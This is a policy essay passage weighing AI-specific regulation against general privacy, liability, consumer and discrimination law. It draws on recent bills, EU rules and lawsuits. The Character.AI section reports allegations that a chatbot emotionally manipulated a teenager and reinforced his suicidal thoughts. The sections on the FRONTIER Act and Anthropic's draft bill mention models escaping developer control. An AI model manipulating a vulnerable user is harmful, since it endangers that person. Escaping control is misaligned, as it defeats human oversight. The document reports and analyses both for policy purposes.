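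The proposal is also dated. In 2015 Marchant and Wallach wrote that no regulatory agency had jurisdiction over the potential risks of AI, and they recommended AI for a pilot partly because few bodies oversaw it yet. Since then governments have passed AI laws and set up bodies such as Britain's safety institute. A new committee would now have far more to coordinate, but it would struggle to take a central role among so many organizations. Wallach and Marchant had noticed this by 2018, and stressed that a committee should support existing organizations without interfering with their authority.

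### Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office

In October 2024, the British government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office, a small body in its science ministry that covers several technologies. It began with engineering biology; space; drones and other autonomous technology; and AI and digital technology in healthcare. According to techUK's *Regulatory Innovation Office announces two new priority areas and Front Door pilot* (2026), the office added robotics and defense in January 2026.

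The office works through existing regulators. In March 2025, for example, it agreed with transport ministers on six priorities for drone regulation, including a simpler process for changing the use of airspace, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026). This is a sensible way to deal with rules that outlive their purpose, like the American drone waivers that Chisholm complains about, because someone in government has the job of noticing them.

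The Regulatory Innovation Office says that it worked with more than 40 regulators in its first year. It expects engineering biology projects it funds to halve approval times for novel foods. It also credits its work on drones with helping to cut some hospital blood deliveries from over 30 minutes by van to two minutes by air, though that difference is mostly due to using a drone instead of a van. The office reported these results itself, and several are forecasts.

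The office has a narrower purpose than Marchant and Wallach had in mind. Its chairman, David Willetts, told a UK parliamentary committee that it concentrates on regulatory barriers to innovation, whereas a coordinating committee would look for missing rules as well as unnecessary ones. Ministers also choose the office's priorities, which have included AI only in particular fields, chiefly healthcare. The office's work shows that one team can help many regulators with several technologies, but not whether such a team would warn of a danger that ministers would rather ignore.

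### What broad principles can decide

One objection to a common framework is that principles broad enough to cover every technology settle few cases. Suppose an employer wants staff to wear a headband that monitors their concentration. Most governments will agree that human rights, safety and innovation matter, but those principles don't determine whether a worker who might lose the job by refusing has really consented, or how long the employer may keep the readings. To answer those questions, a legislator has to write a rule or a judge has to extend an existing one.

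Even binding law can be too general. Paweł Świeboda, who works on neurotechnology at a Brussels think tank, told Science|Business that existing EU law on data, products and medical devices might cover harmful uses of neurotechnology. But he thought Europe might need a dedicated law, because the current rules don't distinguish between a person's knee and their brain. Principles meant to cover quantum computers as well would be even less specific to the brain.

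Supporters can accept all this and say that a framework is there to make governments ask questions in time. A ministry following one would look ahead, consult people before companies have invested heavily, and check which agency is responsible. In the headband case, the government might then settle the rules on brain data before employers bought the equipment.

The OECD's main example of the need for foresight is generative AI, whose release, it says, "took many by surprise." The surprise is good evidence that governments were unprepared, but it doesn't show that horizon scanning would have prepared them. Scanning might have helped, since an office following general-purpose models could have questioned the AI Act's original focus on particular uses before ChatGPT was released.

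A warning also has to reach someone who must respond. The Framework doesn't require anyone to respond, and neither would Marchant and Wallach's committees. Requiring agencies to reply publicly to each warning, and to give reasons if they decline to act, would make warnings harder to ignore without creating another regulator.

Sharing some of this work would also save money, since few governments can afford a separate foresight office for every technology. The same staff could scan for new developments, run public consultations and organize regulatory sandboxes across technologies. There is much less to gain from merging jobs that need specialists, such as testing a language model or judging the safety of an engineered microbe.

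## The case for rules written for AI

A common framework can help officials notice a problem, but someone still has to write the rule that deals with it. Supporters of AI-specific rules doubt that judges and existing agencies can do this by extending general law. They argue that AI systems take actions, develop abilities nobody specified, and work in ways even their makers can't explain. They add that thousands of products can rely on one model, and that the worst harms would be too large for lawsuits to remedy.

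### The premises

Most legal systems divide the world into persons, who have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. When an object causes harm, a court looks for a person to hold responsible, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a car. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that this works best when people control the object and can predict its behavior. AI systems often behave in ways that nobody predicted, and some scholars see a "responsibility gap," a mismatch between whom the law blames and who seems to deserve the blame. Alexander and colleagues think courts may still manage today's cases by treating AI as an object, and worry more about future systems. This suggests that general law will come under strain, not that it has already failed.

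Opacity is a more immediate problem. An inspector can check an aircraft part against a written description of what it should do. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn't Law* that nobody can check a deep-learning system this way, because its behavior emerges from training instead of deliberate design. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, if nobody can find out why a system rejected a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the applicant was treated unfairly. Discrimination is still illegal, but the victim may be unable to prove it.

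Human managers' reasoning is opaque too, and a court can compare how an AI system treats different groups without knowing how it works inside. Opacity is therefore a good reason to make companies test their systems and keep records, but a weaker reason to write a new definition of discrimination.

The third premise is that general-purpose models can have abilities their makers didn't plan. General law rarely requires anyone to check a product for abilities its maker never advertised. The risks also depend on how a model is used. For example, a customer-service chatbot may be fairly harmless until someone uses it to give mental health advice.

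The developer can also often prevent harm with the least effort. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, products built on it may have the same ability. A thousand companies could each test for it, but few could see the training data or retrain the model. The developer can test once and fix the problem or withhold the model. This reasoning works for dangers that carry over from a model to the products built on it, but applies much less to harms like biased hiring.

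The last premise is that an AI accident could do more damage than the company responsible could ever pay for. Liability can't deter a company from taking such a risk, so supporters want controls before an accident. Judge and colleagues cite aviation and nuclear power as dangerous industries that expert agencies have overseen successfully. For AI they recommend a central authority, licenses, compulsory disclosure of training data and the power to intervene quickly. They also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will behave within set limits. Such proofs are hard to produce for today's opaque models, so Judge and colleagues want governments to contain the risks from these models while supporting research on provably safe designs.

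These premises support different kinds of law. Opacity matters most in ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, so it supports broad rules across many sectors. Hidden abilities, a single point of control and the possibility of catastrophe support narrow rules for a few powerful models.

### Against the law of the horse

In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) use similar premises to reject Easterbrook's view that general principles suffice. They say his view dates from a time when digital systems were fairly simple. They also describe a "pacing problem," in which regulators fall behind because they usually act after harm has occurred and know less than developers do.

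Currie and colleagues sort these risks by where they arise. Functional risks come from the system itself, such as biased training data, and call for testing before sale. Structural risks affect society as a whole, such as disinformation, lost jobs and a few firms' control of AI infrastructure. They suggest addressing these by banning particular uses or building public alternatives. Relational risks come from unequal power and knowledge, as when OpenAI withheld the training data for GPT-4. One remedy is to let regulators inspect secret data without publishing it.

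Their article is an editorial for a journal's special issue and doesn't test whether AI-specific rules work better. One of its main examples partly supports Easterbrook. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy within months of its release, using existing data protection law, while the EU was still negotiating its rules for such models. Some of the other examples are weak, including a McDonald's tool that couldn't interpret orders, which gives little reason to pass a statute. Structural risks such as concentrated markets and lost jobs may also be a poor fit for AI law, since competition and labor law deal with them more directly.

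In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues call for a new model of how technologies such as AI disrupt the legal system as a whole. They argue that regulating AI reactively, one field at a time, leads regulators to misjudge how severe the risks are and overlook risks that cross fields. They also argue that this approach treats symptoms instead of causes, discourages planning, and fails because the technology changes so fast.

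The point about causes is the most persuasive. Suppose hospitals, banks and welfare offices all use a model with the same flaw. Each regulator sees a few odd errors in its own field, and nobody traces them to the model. Requiring the developer to report faults to one office would help. The point about planning is less convincing, because a horizontal law can miss things too, as the EU's first draft of the AI Act did.

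### The broad version

The AI Act, the leading broad law, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping online photographs to build face recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

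High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), EU legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Ordinary chatbots fall below the high-risk level, and most other AI, such as spam filters, has no new duties.

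Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give instructions to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law. If a model is above the "systemic risk" line, its provider must also test it, including with deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. The provider must then reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The Act therefore responds to both groups of premises, addressing opaque decisions with rules about use and hidden abilities with rules about models.

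Broad laws have been hard to defend politically. Currie and colleagues note that 44 European technology executives asked for a pause to the Act in June 2025. Colorado's law on AI in important decisions fared worse. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that a court blocked its enforcement after the Justice Department intervened against it, and that state lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation. These cases show that broad duties attract strong opposition, but not whether the duties protect people, since companies had not yet had to comply.

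### Why the Council of Europe wrote a new treaty

In its *Feasibility Study* (2020), the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, considered whether the Council should update its existing treaties or write a new one. Updating could have meant adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights or revising the Council's data protection convention. The committee found that no international treaty was designed for AI and that existing ones left gaps. A data protection treaty, for instance, covers only personal data, while the human rights convention states rights in general terms and offers little guidance on technical matters such as testing or human oversight.

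The Council opened a separate Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its drafters wanted governments to apply existing human rights throughout the life of an AI system and did not intend to create new rights, so most of the treaty's principles are not specific to AI. The treaty is also stricter for governments than for companies, because each country can decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private firms or address their risks by other measures.

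### The narrow version

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both narrow laws aimed at catastrophic risks, but they differ in details such as how long a developer has to report a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A federal draft in June included an expanded version of the audits required by Illinois's SB 315, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

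Congress has several competing proposals but has passed none. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

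The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier.

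The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible question, but it is very hard to answer for disasters that have almost never happened, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different approach, an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, according to *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (Raw Story, 2026). In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that insiders thought only one bill had a chance before 2027, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

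On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, so companies may have to choose their auditors before seeing them. Because the commitments are voluntary, much of their legal force would have to come from general law, as with the voluntary standards that Wallach and Marchant describe.

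### Who checks the models and who can stop them

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft turned a policy framework the company had promoted since June into legal text, and called the policies "sensible," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates objected mainly to the draft's rules on evaluators, emergency powers and state law.

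Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would bring in outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

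Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license a verifier only if it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. Commerce would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected against catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act also lets companies pay for their annual audits, so auditors would have a financial reason to go easy on clients under either bill. But licensing seems to be an advantage, because a verifier that went easy on a client could lose its license.

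The bills differ even more on emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

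One reason to limit the Secretary's power is that the Secretary is a political appointee who could halt a model under the FRONTIER Act even if the official in charge of AI security disagreed. Even Hashim, a critic of Anthropic's draft, sees it as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch." But requiring a full court case before any order is dangerous when the risk is imminent. A temporary order with prompt court review would protect companies while letting officials act in time. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this because its provisional orders lapse.

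Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment, and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

### Do special rules suit the companies that ask for them?

Critics such as Teachout suspect that AI companies want their own rules so they can escape everyone else's. One version is that big companies favor regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. This explanation doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well, because the act's main duties apply only to companies that spend billions. Companies also disagree about how much oversight they want.

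More plausibly, companies would accept special rules in exchange for protection from other laws. The FRONTIER Act gives such protection to the verifiers that assess AI models, but not to developers. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its verifier only over death or serious injury, and would need strong evidence of willful misconduct. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Firms might refuse to do this work if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the immunity also removes a reason to be careful.

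The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, new state duties on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving consumer protection and child safety to the states, according to BillTrack50. Its sponsors want a single national standard instead of a "patchwork" of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

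Safety advocates disagree about how much this is worth. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the bill's June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. The advocacy group ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), considered the July version better but still inadequate.

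Anthropic's draft would preempt similar state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now. If so, an AI-specific law could leave the public with less protection than general law alone.

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Critics doubted that the October draft was rigorous enough. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

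The case for preemption depends on how much trouble conflicting state laws cause. So far the differences look manageable. For example, a company could satisfy both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Fifty states with different testing rules would be a bigger burden. Congress could set minimum duties and let states exceed them, as it often does in environmental law. It could also make preemption temporary, as the June draft did with a three-year limit. Companies would then have a common standard, and states could act again if Congress let the federal rules become outdated.

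## How privacy, liability and discrimination law have coped with AI

Whether AI needs its own rules depends partly on how well existing laws work. Since 2023, regulators and private citizens in Europe and the United States have used privacy, liability, consumer and discrimination law against AI companies. Some companies changed their products or settled, but few cases have produced a ruling on whether a company broke the law.

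### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organizations that handle personal data, whatever technology they use. An organization needs a legal basis for handling the data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. It must tell people what it does with their data, and they can ask it to correct or erase the data. These duties suit a company that keeps its customers' details in a database, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT on huge amounts of text, including text about people who had never dealt with the company.

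OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* records that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had opened an investigation by 30 March. The Garante also issued an emergency ban. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after giving people more information and a way to object to its use of their data.

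The penalty took much longer. In December 2024, after investigating for more than a year, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed them (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

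The court annulled OpenAI's fine on jurisdictional grounds, without clearing the company of breaking the GDPR. Under the regulation's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cases for the whole EU. OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the breach, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act. But as Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and the court ruled that the Garante had then lost jurisdiction. Three years after Italy banned ChatGPT, the case had not settled whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

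This is weak evidence for AI-specific rules, because the same thing could have happened in a case against an airline. The problem is how the GDPR divides work among national regulators. The AI Act avoids it for general-purpose models by having the Commission supervise them, and legislators could centralize large privacy cases in the same way. But the delay does more damage in AI than in industries whose products change more slowly. By the time the court ruled, the OpenAI models that the Garante investigated had been replaced several times over.

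### Personal data inside a model

Even a regulator with clear jurisdiction has to decide how privacy law applies to a trained model. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, that together determine what the model writes. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so if the weights count as anonymous, it doesn't apply to the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that national authorities should judge them case by case (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, either directly or through questions, is insignificant, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The authority must consider every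 extraction method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

A developer will find it hard to show that nobody can get personal data out of a model, since researchers keep finding new ways to do so. The EDPB's opinion also left open how much testing is enough. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues reported that companies welcomed one clear answer, that developers can rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis, but had hoped for more practical solutions and were only partway to having them.

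The GDPR's rights to erase and correct data are harder to apply to AI models. Suppose a woman asks a company to erase her address. The company can delete it from a customer database, but no single weight in a model holds it, because training spreads each document's influence over many weights. The company could remove the address from the training data and retrain the model, at great expense. It could also filter the model's answers, though the address might still be recoverable from the weights. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning," which adjusts a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but it is difficult to prove that the information is gone.

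Correction is just as awkward. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the company may have no false entry to fix.

Regulators can make a company destroy an AI model. Jones (2026), in the opinion piece *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, gives two American examples. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required the weight-loss company WW International to destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo program had collected from children under 13. The FTC also made Everalbum, a photo app maker, destroy algorithms built on its users' biometric information. European authorities can do the same, since the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists deleting a model as a possible remedy.

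General law can therefore require a company to destroy a model's weights, but that remedy is probably too severe for the largest models. Few people would notice the loss of a diet program's algorithm, but hundreds of millions use ChatGPT, so a regulator is unlikely to order OpenAI to destroy its models for mishandling part of the training data.

An AI-specific duty to keep records could allow smaller remedies. If developers had to record where their training data came from and what people had agreed to, a regulator could work out which models a violation affected. The AI Act's public summary of training data is too general for that.

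### Two European directives on liability

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an update to the EU's 1985 product liability directive and a separate directive on liability for AI. Only the update became law.

Under product liability law, victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's 1985 directive suited physical goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Because it covers all software, courts won't have to decide what counts as AI.

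The new directive also deals with opacity, one of the main reasons people give for AI-specific rules. Suppose an app recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and the patient can't find out why. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court must presume the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

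A company also stays liable for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, which eases the problem Wang and colleagues see with adapted models.

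However, the directive compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of personal files. Someone rejected for a job by biased software can't claim under it, and neither can someone who loses savings by following a chatbot's advice. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business.

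A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may rely heavily on this defense, since they often can't predict what a model will do. Courts will have to decide whether a developer that couldn't find a fault should have tested more or waited before releasing the model.

The AI Liability Directive, which covered claims in which the victim has to show fault, might have helped some of the people the update leaves out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence victims needed and let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation.

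One committee of the European Parliament considered the proposed AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry was pushing for simpler regulation at the time. The Commission published the formal notice in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). It has said that it will consider a revised proposal or another approach (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

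The technology-neutral proposal passed and the AI-specific one failed, but their subject matter may explain this as well as the AI label does. The product directive updated rules that all member states already shared. The AI directive would have changed how national courts handle fault, which differs from one country to another.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, people harmed by chatbots have relied on general liability law, most of it made by state courts. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Jones, the complaint alleged that a chatbot had emotionally manipulated him, drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Garcia also sued Google, which had invested heavily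 in the company. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that her claims included wrongful death, product liability and unfair business practices, none of which required a law about AI.

The court first had to decide whether a chatbot app is a product. American product liability law developed around goods such as cars and drugs, and courts have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product and let claims against the company, its founders and Google go ahead. She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, stresses that the ruling was procedural. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death.

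No court will decide those questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a repost of a CNN report, reports five settled cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, two years after she filed it.

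The settlement spared a grieving family a trial, but it gives later families little to rely on. Judge Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and nobody outside the settlement knows what the claims were worth.

Some families also have to argue about whether they can go to court at all, because online services' terms often send disputes to private arbitration. In Texas, one child's claims against Character.AI had to wait until an arbitrator decided that the arbitration clause didn't cover them. A judge let the case resume in October 2025, according to *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). Within three months, the parties had asked the court to pause it again because of the settlement.

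The lawsuits may still have made the product safer. After families sued, Character.AI added messages that direct users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is some evidence for Teachout's view that liability changes what companies do before a court rules. However, the lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company, which Senate Democrats were also investigating, and the changes came after children had died.

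### When the defendant can't pay

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court papers, it blamed high costs and potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. The costs seem to have mattered most. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from 404 Media, which reported on the chief executive's declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

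An American bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually have to pursue them as creditors, ranking behind lenders whose loans are secured by the company's assets. Character.AI has also asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the app could continue under a new owner while people it has already harmed can claim only against the old company.

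The old company won't have much money. It reported debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The highest bidder for the app and its models, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (the cash figure is from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a license to the company's technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

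Plaintiffs who sue a small AI company can be left with little to collect. Voice actors sued Lovo, an AI voice generator company, for training its software on their voices without proper permission. A judge paused the suit in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The court had not yet ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss.

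Victims are better off if a richer defendant shares liability. Google, which can afford to pay, took part in the settlement of the Character.AI cases. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's two founders as defendants along with the company. But if a startup has no wealthy partner, its victims may have no defendant who can pay them.

Two possible remedies are compulsory insurance, which many countries already require of drivers, and compensation funds. The EU's new product liability directive lets governments use such funds when a liable company is insolvent, but doesn't require it. Neither remedy has to be specific to AI, although AI startups are obvious candidates because they can reach millions of people while losing money.

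The bankruptcy also raises the problem of personal data inside a model. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to attach nine conditions on child safety and privacy to any sale. The draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them from the sale.

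Character.AI says it won't give the buyer any accounts or data of users under 18. But the sale includes its models, and Jones points out that deleting children's conversations doesn't remove what a model learned from them. He wants the judge to pause the sale until someone has checked how the company built its models. Such a check seems feasible, because Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where the training data came from and which consents applied. But bankruptcy courts exist mainly to get creditors paid, and the company loses more money with every week of delay.

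### Consumer protection

The FTC is now investigating the largest AI developers under a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that dates from 1938. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

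A subpoena gives a general regulator access to the kind of internal records that the FRONTIER Act would open to auditors. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models, so the company evidently takes the old law seriously. The investigation has produced no findings yet.

The FTC's powers have limits that matter for AI. To prove deception, it has to identify a misleading claim or omission, so a developer that promises less about safety gives it fewer claims to challenge. To prove unfairness, it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

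States have similar laws and have used them more aggressively. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of reusing people's data to train its model and of hiding how it collected and used children's data. The state has also sued under its general privacy law, alleging that the company failed to check ages and obtain parents' consent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The Connecticut Attorney General announced that a coalition of 42 attorneys general had written to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to demand better safeguards for chatbots. The letter has no legal force, but the attorneys general can sue if the companies ignore it.

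### Discrimination

US law bans employers from discriminating by race, sex, disability or age, among other grounds. Some of these bans also cover "disparate impact," where a practice puts a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Congress wrote these laws between the 1960s and 1990 for employers, employment agencies and their agents, long before employers bought software to screen applicants.

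In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications. He alleged that its AI screening discriminated by race, age and disability. The case tested how far discrimination law extends. Workday could argue that employment law didn't apply to it because it was not the employer for the jobs he wanted, and an employer could say that it had only followed the software's recommendation.

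The judge, Rita Lin, closed most of this gap without a new statute. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, since they had plausibly delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, says in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the decision could greatly increase liability for companies that sell AI hiring tools.

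In May 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard of proof at that stage was low. The decision still matters because a large group can compare results and demand the company's data to find out whether the software treats older people worse, which an applicant can't tell from a single rejection letter.

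Since then the two sides have argued largely about old law. In January 2026, Workday contended that the age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing two federal appeals courts that agreed, according to HR Dive. That question would be the same if a clerk had sorted the applications by hand. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law too in June. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

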